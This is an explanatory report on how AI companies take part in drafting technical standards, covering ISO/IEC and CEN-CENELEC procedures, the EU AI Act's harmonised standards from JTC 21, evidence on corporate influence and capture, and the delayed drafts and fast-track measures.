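# How frontier AI companies take part in writing technical standards

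## What technical standards are and how a company takes part in writing them

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised group sets out how to build, test or manage something. Standards cover the size of shipping containers, the strength of bicycle helmets and the way a laboratory keeps its records. Those for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and, so far, less exact. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) sorts AI standards by purpose. Some define terms, some describe how an organisation should run processes such as handling risk, some set out how to measure or test a system and what result it must reach, and some let different systems connect. When Fort wrote, standards bodies had put most of their AI work into vocabulary and had begun to move on to management, while measurement and testing lagged behind.

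Statutes usually state goals for a provider, such as managing risks, keeping a system accurate and letting humans oversee it. A standard turns such a goal into steps that a company can follow and an auditor can check. Much of what the law demands in practice depends on those steps, so it matters who writes them. AI companies take part, including the frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), which train the most capable general-purpose models.

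### Four kinds of venue

The best-known standards organizations are formal bodies made up of national delegations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have countries as members, each represented by a national standards body such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Their joint subcommittee on AI is SC 42. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, and their joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards for the EU's AI Act. A company cannot join any of these bodies as a voting member, so it has to work through a national standards body or through an association that the committee admits as a guest.

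Government agencies that publish voluntary guidance work differently. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), staff write a draft, ask the public for comments and decide alone what to change. Because no group has to agree to it, the result is strictly speaking guidance and not a standard, but companies and legislators often use it as a standard.

In an open industry consortium, companies or individual engineers join directly, rather than through national delegations, and write specifications together. The Standards Association of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, is similar. Fort does not consider it truly international because its participants come disproportionately from the United States.

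Trade associations represent their members, and some also publish the practices those members have agreed on. The Frontier Model Forum does this for leading AI developers.

An ISO or IEC committee can take a document that an outside organisation has published and issue it as a "Publicly Available Specification", which is quicker to produce than a full standard but has a lower status. A company can therefore agree on a text with its peers before bringing it to ISO or IEC.

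### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC have the most elaborate procedure, and it is the clearest example of where a company can act. ISO/IEC (2026) set it out in the *Directives, Part 1*, a single rule book that replaced separate supplements for each organisation. The rule book took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in May. Suppose a company wants an international standard for reporting AI incidents.

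The company cannot propose a standard itself. The right to propose belongs to national bodies, committees and their secretariats, the central management of ISO and IEC, and outside organisations in "category A liaison". Liaison is a guest status without a vote. It is open only to non-profit organisations, which can include industrial consortia and manufacturers' associations but not a single company. So the company must persuade its national body to make the proposal or go through an association. This can be worth the effort, because the proposer nominates the project leader and is expected to make every effort to supply a first working draft, much of which tends to survive the committee's editing. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and if at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, promise to send experts. A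 vote against it without a written reason does not count.

A working group then writes the text. National bodies and liaison organisations appoint its members. Experts appointed by a country act in a personal capacity, not as its delegates, though many have an employer who pays for their time. A committee may cap the number of experts per country or liaison organisation, but ISO/IEC set no such cap per employer, so one multinational may have staff in the same group through several countries. The project leader normally leads the discussion. Under the 2026 rules, a committee may also appoint a project editor to maintain the text. The editor must follow the group's instructions but has some choice over what to include when condensing a long discussion into a few sentences. The convenor, who runs the group's meetings, serves terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms.

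Once the group agrees, its draft goes to the national bodies for at least eight weeks of comment. Each country settles its position in a national mirror committee, where a company can argue its case most directly, alongside academics, officials and others with time to take part. The committee developing the standard must respond to every comment but does not have to accept any.

The committee's chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Unanimity is not required. An objector has a right to be heard and can appeal after losing, but has no veto. The committee's leadership also decides, case by case, which interests count as concerned and whether an objector speaks for an important part of them. A chair has no vote and must set aside any national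 position, but the power to make these judgements makes the post worth having.

Countries first vote formally on the text at this stage, in an enquiry ballot that lasts twelve weeks. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. The count excludes abstentions and rejections without technical comments. If thirty participating members vote and nobody else does, eight rejections with technical comments defeat the draft because they exceed a quarter of the votes, even though the twenty-two votes in favour exceed two-thirds. A draft that passes and needs no technical change goes straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and it usually faces a final six-week ballot under the same conditions. Countries can only accept or reject the text in that ballot, so a company that wants different wording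 must act well before then.

ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. A participant who dislikes a project may therefore be able to stop it by slowing it down.

After a standard is published, ISO and IEC own the copyright and sell the text. Fort points out that most of their standards are behind a paywall because the organisations depend on the income.

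### How a voluntary text gains force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard as such. It gains force when somebody with power over a company leans on it.

The EU has the most developed system for using standards to support legislation. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law. If the Commission finds the result adequate, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that anyone who follows this "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply in another way, but it must then explain how its method satisfies the law, which is slower and riskier. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the odd legal status of these standards. Private organisations write them and their use is voluntary, yet the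 EU's Court of Justice held in the *James Elliott* case of 2016 that they form part of EU law. No parliament debates the wording, and the Official Journal prints the reference without the full text. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard that falls short of the legislation.

Standards can also gain force without legislation. A ministry or corporate customer can require a standard in its contracts, so a supplier that ignores it loses the sale. Auditors can certify companies against a standard, and buyers may come to expect the certificate. In a negligence lawsuit, a judge may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and a government that departs from them may have to explain why.

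### Should companies be in the room?

One argument for including companies in writing standards is that they have technical knowledge the committees need. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a "technical deficit" in which legislatures and regulators struggle to translate legal demands into technical ones as fast as AI changes. Clark works at Anthropic, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry, but its core is hard to dispute. Developers know what their systems can do and which tests can be run. Without them, a committee might require a measurement that nobody knows how to make. Including companies also makes adoption more likely, since people are more willing to use a standard they helped write. A voluntary standard has no effect if companies refuse to use it.

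The public comments that US federal agencies receive on possible rules offer a partial check on how much knowledge companies bring. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. University commenters cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This weakens the assumption that evidence comes mainly from industry, at least where submissions are public. It does not show that companies know less, because an engineer may know something valuable that has no published source, and a public comment is different from three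 years in a working group.

The first objection to this system is the cost of taking part. Participants or their employers bear much of the cost of writing a standard, which includes travel and experts' working time. A large company can pay an engineer to follow a project for three years, whereas a consumer group with a handful of staff has to choose which meetings to attend. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged at least part of the problem when it planned to revise the EU's standardisation rules to make the process faster and easier to enter, especially for small firms and startups.

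The more familiar worry is that companies will shape standards in their own interest. A company gains if the standard describes what it already does, because only its competitors then have to change. It also gains if the standard is so vague that any practice meets it.

The hardest objection is that standards committees can make political decisions that look technical. For example, engineers can measure how often an AI system that screens job applicants wrongly rejects men and women, but a committee that writes an acceptable gap between the two rates into a standard is answering a political question. Hadfield and Clark call this the "democratic deficit" of industry standards. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to find ways of achieving them. Ho-Dac argues that because the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights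 as well as health and safety, its standards must also deal with rights, and people with expertise in rights should help write them. ANEC, the EU-funded group that represents consumers in European standard-setting, wants standardisation to follow political decisions and the Commission to keep the final responsibility for checking standards against EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

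Both arguments seem sound but incomplete. Companies should help write technical standards, but it is still unclear who else takes part and whether anyone can overrule the companies.

### What would count as capture

Critics often go further and say that the industry has captured the process. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gave the definition of capture that most later discussion uses, which covers both the rules as written and the way officials apply them. On this definition, an industry has captured its regulation if it deliberately makes the rules serve its own interests instead of the public's, and does so "consistently or repeatedly" (quoted in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, New Rambler Review).

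That sets three tests. The rules must have shifted repeatedly, so one bad clause is not enough. They must have shifted away from the public interest, so a rule that suits both companies and the public does not qualify. And the industry must have caused the shift on purpose. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* explains that this last condition is needed because laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce rules that favour one group over another.

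A majority of seats on a committee meets none of the three tests. It shows that companies had the opportunity to shape the standard, but not whether they agreed with each other, what they asked for, whether they got it, or whether the text became worse as a result. Companies could also steer a standard with a small minority of seats if one of their people edited the draft and nobody else had time to read it closely. To show capture, a researcher would want successive drafts, the comments that led to each change, and some idea of what the text would have looked like otherwise, but standards committees tend to keep their drafts and comments private.

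The middle test is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking at statutes, where a legislature has already stated the public's aims, and asking whether the rule serves them. This works rather well for a standard that supports a law, since one can compare the two texts, but it is of little use for a voluntary standard with no law behind it.

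Regulatory capture comes in degrees, and Moss and Carpenter reject the older view that powerful firms always buy their regulators. People who allege capture also have motives of their own. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) uses data on 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that those who lose a policy fight apply the label differently from those who win it.

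### What is known about AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts and asked which channels of industry influence on US policy mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as lobbying and private meetings) in 13, influence through academia in 10, and managing information, usually by withholding it, in 9. The social or intellectual status of industry figures and influence through the media each came up in 7.

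The first author conducted all the interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, including four in Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the sample included none. The counts therefore show what informed outsiders believed nearly three years ago, not how much any channel achieved. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about the extent of industry influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the classic scenario, in which large firms use regulation to keep out competitors.

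Interviewees said little about standards bodies. One, at an EU think tank, suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the bodies' work. Another thought that the many industry comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could be a limited case of overwhelming an agency with information. The remarks on agenda-setting are probably more useful here. Interviewees worried that safety policies companies had written for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, would become the starting point for regulation. If they are right, a company may shape a standard before any committee has met, because its policy is the only detailed text available.

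*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader study, examined news coverage of major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show which methods companies use in public, but they are a poor guide to what happens in working groups, where journalists are seldom present.

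Little of this evidence is specifically about frontier developers. Wei and colleagues count cloud companies, hardware suppliers, trade associations and firms that only deploy AI as "industry", and Tran and colleagues' "business" category is broader still. Google is both a frontier developer and an older large technology company. But IBM and Microsoft had staff on standards committees long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so a count of "big tech" seats may not show whether either of the newer firms takes part. Frontier developers and other companies can also have conflicting interests. For example, a developer and a company that builds products on its model would each like the duties to fall on the other.

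Five questions help to track these differences across venues. Who drafts the text, and who pays the drafters? Who votes on it, if anyone does? What can outsiders read, and can they read it in time to object? What force does the finished text have, whether through a law, a contract, an audit or a court? Who can reject it?

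## Who drafts the European standards for high-risk AI

AI companies help write standards in many places, but few of those standards will have as much legal force as the ones from JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Its main drafts support the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems. These are systems used in areas such as education, employment, the courts and critical infrastructure, or inside products that EU safety law already covers. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts high-risk systems at an estimated 10 to 15% of all AI.

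### From the Act to a presumption of conformity

The Act leaves most details of its requirements for high-risk systems open. Article 9, for instance, requires the risk that remains after the provider's precautions to be "acceptable", but the Act does not define how much risk that is. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act, and for most such systems it can do this without an outside auditor. A standard may then be the only detailed text guiding the company's judgement of whether its system conforms.

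In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to draft standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC had the right to refuse the request, but they accepted it. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with a new request based on the Act as adopted.

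JTC 21 drafts the European standards for high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat. Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed the adopted text and cited it in the Official Journal.

The European Commission also had seven observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Observers attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a requirement should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should apply to the product, not to the company that makes it. The officials found problems with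 the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

The Commission plans to use its own staff for the final assessment as well. For earlier laws it used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which also has people on JTC 21. If a standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it and may write its own "common specifications" instead. But it does not think it has the right to change technical content that satisfies the law, so JTC 21 chooses among the many reasonable definitions of "acceptable".

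The committee also decides how much its standards require. Its chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards organisations tend to describe a process rather than require an outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce. For example, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said a company could follow every step in a standard for finding and correcting biased data, and its system could still discriminate.

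### Drafting and voting

JTC 21 has five working groups. One advises on strategy. The others deal with operational matters (risk management, quality management and conformity assessment), engineering (including datasets and bias), foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. Under Part 2 of the CEN-CENELEC *Internal Regulations* (2026), experts in working groups serve in a personal capacity, as at ISO and IEC, but they should know their countries' positions, because a draft that ignores those positions may fail later.

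A finished draft goes to the full committee, where each country may have up to three delegates present. Each national body must make sure its delegates present a view that takes account of all the interests affected. The chair looks for consensus, but if that fails, members can decide by majority.

The draft then enters a twelve-week Enquiry, during which the public can comment and the national bodies vote. JTC 21 has to decide what to do about each comment. The national bodies then normally hold an eight-week Formal Vote, in which they can only accept or reject the final text.

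No company votes at either stage. In CEN, at least 55% of the members voting must support a draft, and their countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the members voting and 71% of the votes after weighting them by country. Neither organisation counts abstentions.

When the Commission has requested the standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice: once for all members and once for the members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. They introduced this for decisions launched from 10 July 2023, after a change in EU law (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, approval by the EEA members is enough to approve the draft. If the EEA members reject it but the full membership accepts it, the technical board that supervises the work seeks a consensus.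 If that fails, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. The British, Swiss and Turkish bodies can therefore take part and vote, but they cannot get a requested standard approved against the will of the EEA members.

The population test gives large countries a lot of weight. Suppose all the EEA members vote on a draft in CEN and only Germany, France and the Netherlands oppose it. Almost 90% of the members are in favour, but their countries have only about 63% of the population, so the draft fails the EEA count. A company that wanted to stop a standard could therefore concentrate on a few big national committees, although it would still have to persuade each one.

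### One company in several countries

A multinational takes part in this system through its local offices. Its German subsidiary can join DIN and sit on the German mirror committee, while its Irish subsidiary does the same at the Irish standards body, NSAI. In each country the company pays a membership fee and argues for the national position it prefers. It can also ask the national body to nominate one of its employees to the delegation or to a JTC 21 working group. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can do this in every country where it has a branch. Shrishak said that in Google's place, "I would send my best people to Germany, France, and then echo everywhere".

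A company that joins mirror committees in several countries gets several chances to influence a position, and several experts in the groups that write the text. It still doesn't get several votes, since each committee must agree a position among all its members. Civil society organisations can take the same route, and ANEC encourages them to join their national committees and ask for a nomination. But an organisation with one office and one expert can join in only one country.

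A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, so the evidence here is firmer than elsewhere. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* used Corporate Europe Observatory's figures to put the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and held two of the 89 seats on the British one. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM each had several participants on the French committee. The British list included the same four companies, as well as Google and Meta. British seats now matter less for the AI Act because of the double count, though British experts can still help draft.

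Attendance is probably more uneven than membership. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. Microsoft is one of the companies that can afford to have staff do this writing, and according to the Observatory its employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must keep to the position the country has agreed. However, one JTC 21 expert said that some ways of abstaining make everyone else object, and that a well-timed request for clarification can change a discussion.

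The Commission did not ask ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, to work on these standards, although ETSI covers information technology. ETSI lets companies join directly, and Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the EU reportedly thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. If that was the reason, choosing CEN and CENELEC only partly solved the problem, because companies that cannot join those two directly can still take part through national standards bodies.

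### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their confidentiality rules stop participants from identifying one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people clearly described as members in others' posts, and a few more from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and the remaining 29 from other categories.

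More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative, and nearly a quarter worked for American firms. The Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, as well as people who had recently left some of these companies. Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm also took part, and Philips and the testing company DEKRA had two representatives each. At least two members worked for DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association.

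The Observatory named no specialist frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is the clearest case of a frontier developer on its list. Specialist labs may still have taken part, because the Observatory did not name every employer. Their absence would not be surprising, since the standards apply to providers of high-risk systems, many of whom make products such as medical devices and recruitment software, while the EU deals with general-purpose models through a separate code of practice. The count is evidence about large technology companies but provides little evidence about frontier developers as a group.

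The count also includes only people who advertise their membership. The Observatory saw no reason to expect this to bias the results, but consultants have a commercial reason to mention standards work on LinkedIn that civil servants lack. Several of the Observatory's sources thought the list looked accurate, though the Observatory could not confirm every person on it.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, which allows a check on how wrong the 55% figure could be. If the committee has exactly 200 members and the Observatory identified and classified its 143 people correctly, the 78 from companies and consultancies make up at least 39% of the committee. If all 57 people it missed were also from industry, the share would be 135 out of 200, or 67.5%. By the same reasoning, civil society's share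 is between 6.5% and 35%. The range would be wider for a larger committee, and with 250 members, companies and consultancies could have between 31% and 74% of the seats.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the experts, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But it later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent the experts on 14 March 2025. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people replied or how the task group sorted them. The Commission has no official figures of its own, because the membership list on the platform gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

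The two surveys may be closer than they look, depending largely on how consultants are classified. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independents, the Observatory's data counted the same way would give a similar result, with companies accounting for 54 of its 143 people (38%) and everyone else for 62%. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who is paying, and consultants on JTC 21 do not have to declare their clients. Until CEN and CENELEC publish the questionnaire with its categories and response rate, there is not enough evidence to say whether industry has a majority. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about the drafting of these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

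The number of members may matter less than the hours they can put in. Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts for a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers had the money. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and funds, and were often frustrated. This agrees with what Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory about the advantage of large corporations, which he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

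### What the companies allegedly do there

Participants in a meeting learn each speaker's name and country but not their employer, so someone judging whether there is consensus could mistake one company's position for a broad European view. One expert, whom Corporate Europe Observatory did not name, described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points and later realising that they "all have the same line manager". Dornier said on the record that she had seen one company's expert defend a comment by a colleague who represented a different country. Sources also suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national committees in countries where the companies have no office.

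Shrishak described a less visible way for companies to influence a standard. Drafting often begins with a blank page and a call for contributions, and a company can submit its existing internal policy on the subject. The closer the standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this kind of agenda-setting, which doesn't require a majority. It isn't necessarily sinister, since a committee without a draft may welcome a text that somebody has tried in practice.

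Critics also say that multinationals prefer to write standards in ISO and IEC, where civil society is weaker, and then bring them to Europe. Hallensleben agreed that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and added that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. But the committee declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with JTC 21's inclusiveness task group. And when some participants pushed for the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

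Companies have also paid for meetings. Microsoft and NSAI hosted the committee's plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November, which drew critical comments from academics and civil society on LinkedIn. When asked about the Dublin meeting, the Commission said that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. Hosting may bring companies goodwill and visibility, but nobody has shown that it changed a clause in a standard.

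The same is true of most of these accusations. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, several of whom asked for anonymity, and their accounts of how companies behave support one another. But the Observatory did not publish successive drafts showing that a requirement became weaker after a company commented on it. Its evidence is good that companies had the opportunity to influence the standards, fair on how they behaved, and thin on whether they changed the standards.

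Gornet offers a different explanation for weak standards. In her view, standards organisations avoid hard choices about values by keeping their standards general, so they repeat the ethics charters and legal texts they should make precise. She also thinks that multinationals have too many seats and too much influence, but a vague draft could come from a committee that cannot agree on what fairness means, or that does not think the decision is its to make. Vagueness alone therefore does not establish capture, which requires that the industry weakened the standards on purpose.

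### Groups with a seat but no vote

EU law recognises four organisations that speak for interests that industry might neglect. They are called Annex III organisations after the part of the EU's standardisation regulation that sets their criteria. The four are ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) for the environment, and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. All four follow JTC 21. They can send experts to its meetings, comment on drafts and submit formal opinions, but they cannot vote.

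The EU pays for much of this. According to the Commission, ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS has received €1.65 million in project grants. These grants total about €4.2 million and have to cover every field of standardisation, from toys to machinery, so only part goes to AI. ANEC has also needed private money. The European AI & Society Fund paid for its task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, which began work in April 2025, and the Mercator Foundation financed an earlier project on AI standards.

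Funding does not remove every obstacle these groups face. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to documents, in a committee where some members had twenty years' experience of the procedure. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending the meetings and collecting feedback was a full-time job. The Commission concedes that the groups still have trouble with long projects, the cost of taking part and the way standards organisations govern themselves.

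Three of the four organisations hold leadership posts in JTC 21. SBS provides the convenor of the working group on operational aspects, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important for the Act. ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023, and an ANEC representative recently became its co-chair. ANEC also has experts in every working group. Only ECOS seems to observe without joining the technical discussions. Other civil society organisations are also active, including the children's rights group 5Rights, Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit.

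The Commission says that civil society is far better represented here than in the drafting of other safety standards. This seems right, and several of the civil society experts who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory believed they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. But their influence ends when the working group has finished and the national bodies vote. A convenor from SBS may well resist a rule that suits only Microsoft, but SBS represents businesses, and small AI firms have their own reasons to want light requirements.

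In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would speed up the whole European standards system and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The committee had found a year earlier that these two aims can conflict.

### Late drafts and the fast-track

The original request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the second request moved it to August 2026. In *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to national governments, JTC 21's secretariat gave three reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, building consensus took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting. Making the committee more open could add to the last problem, since it would bring in more newcomers.

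Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing the work to keep it at ISO and IEC. These interviewees had seen the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delay the quality management standard for more than a year. But an honest disagreement would have taken just as long, and the secretariat's explanation does not depend on anyone having acted in bad faith.

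By the autumn of 2025 CEN and CENELEC had decided to intervene. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported two sets of measures by their technical boards. On 30 September the boards froze new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. In mid-October they went further:

- JTC 21 could publish a standard straight after a positive Enquiry vote, without a Formal Vote.
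- Small groups of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and only then show them to the working groups for final comments.

The ordinary rules already allow a committee to skip the Formal Vote when the Enquiry vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. These measures changed the treatment of comments. If JTC 21 skips the Formal Vote under them, comments from the Enquiry are held for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC promised to begin preparing that version immediately after publication, and called the arrangement exceptional and temporary.

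This is a serious loss for outsiders, because the Enquiry is the only stage at which the general public can comment. Anyone in a member country may do so without belonging to the national standards body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, December 2025). Under the fast-track, a consumer group that finds a serious fault can still try to persuade national bodies to vote against the draft. If the group fails, the fault may stay in the version that the Commission cites, and providers may rely on that version until it is replaced.

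The small drafting groups draw on experts who are "already active", and these are disproportionately people whose employers give them time for standards work. On Gornet's evidence, this favours large companies.

Members of the committee objected to the measures. The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that several had warned the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences, especially because the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which agreement was hardest to reach. Neither CMS nor ETUC named the objectors, who may have worked for companies or for civil society. JTC 21's chair took their concerns into account in a plan for applying the decisions. At its plenary in Copenhagen that November, the committee saw a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

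The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Council and the Parliament postponed them by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the missing standards as one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, sets out the new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

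A private committee's lateness helped postpone the Act by sixteen months for the listed uses. Every provider of a system for those uses gained that time, whether or not it contributed to the delay. This gives companies that dislike the Act a motive to slow the standards work in future, even if none did so before. The delay also hurts some companies, especially small ones, which need a finished standard more than firms with large legal departments do.

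### Where the drafts stand

By early December 2026, only one of the requested standards was known to give a presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published. It listed the other main standards for the Act as still under development. The Parliament's researchers reported the same in October.

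| Standard | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft of May 2026; German comment period closed in November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development |
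| prEN 18281 | Testing the accuracy of computer vision | Under development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Under development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development |

The last stages can take about a year even when the experts agree. The working group for EN 18286 approved the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the Enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard describes how a provider should organise itself to comply with the Act, but it does not specify how much bias or risk is acceptable in the system itself.

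The drafts that cover those questions are further behind. CEN and CENELEC sent their members two drafts for Enquiry, both dated May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risk management, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging. In Germany the public could comment on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. DIN sells that draft, listed as *AI Risk Management* (2026), from €173.40, which is a bigger burden for a volunteer than for a company.

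JTC 21 has also rearranged the "trustworthiness framework", which Gornet regards as the main standard for complying with the Act. In November 2025 it had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part, which let the logging part go to Enquiry first.

The Commission cited EN 18286 nine months after its Enquiry ended. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission would cite it in about August 2027, four months before the rules for the listed uses apply. The margin is smaller for the standards on bias and datasets, where the dispute over values is sharpest.

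## ISO/IEC 42001 and the attempt to use it under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, has been available since December 2023. Some JTC 21 participants wanted to use it for the AI Act. If they had succeeded, JTC 21 might never have written EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026.

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, developed ISO/IEC 42001, starting before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later.

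### One country, one vote

SC 42 had 49 participating countries and 26 observers in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). A year later it had more than 50 participants, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States in ISO and provides SC 42's secretariat.

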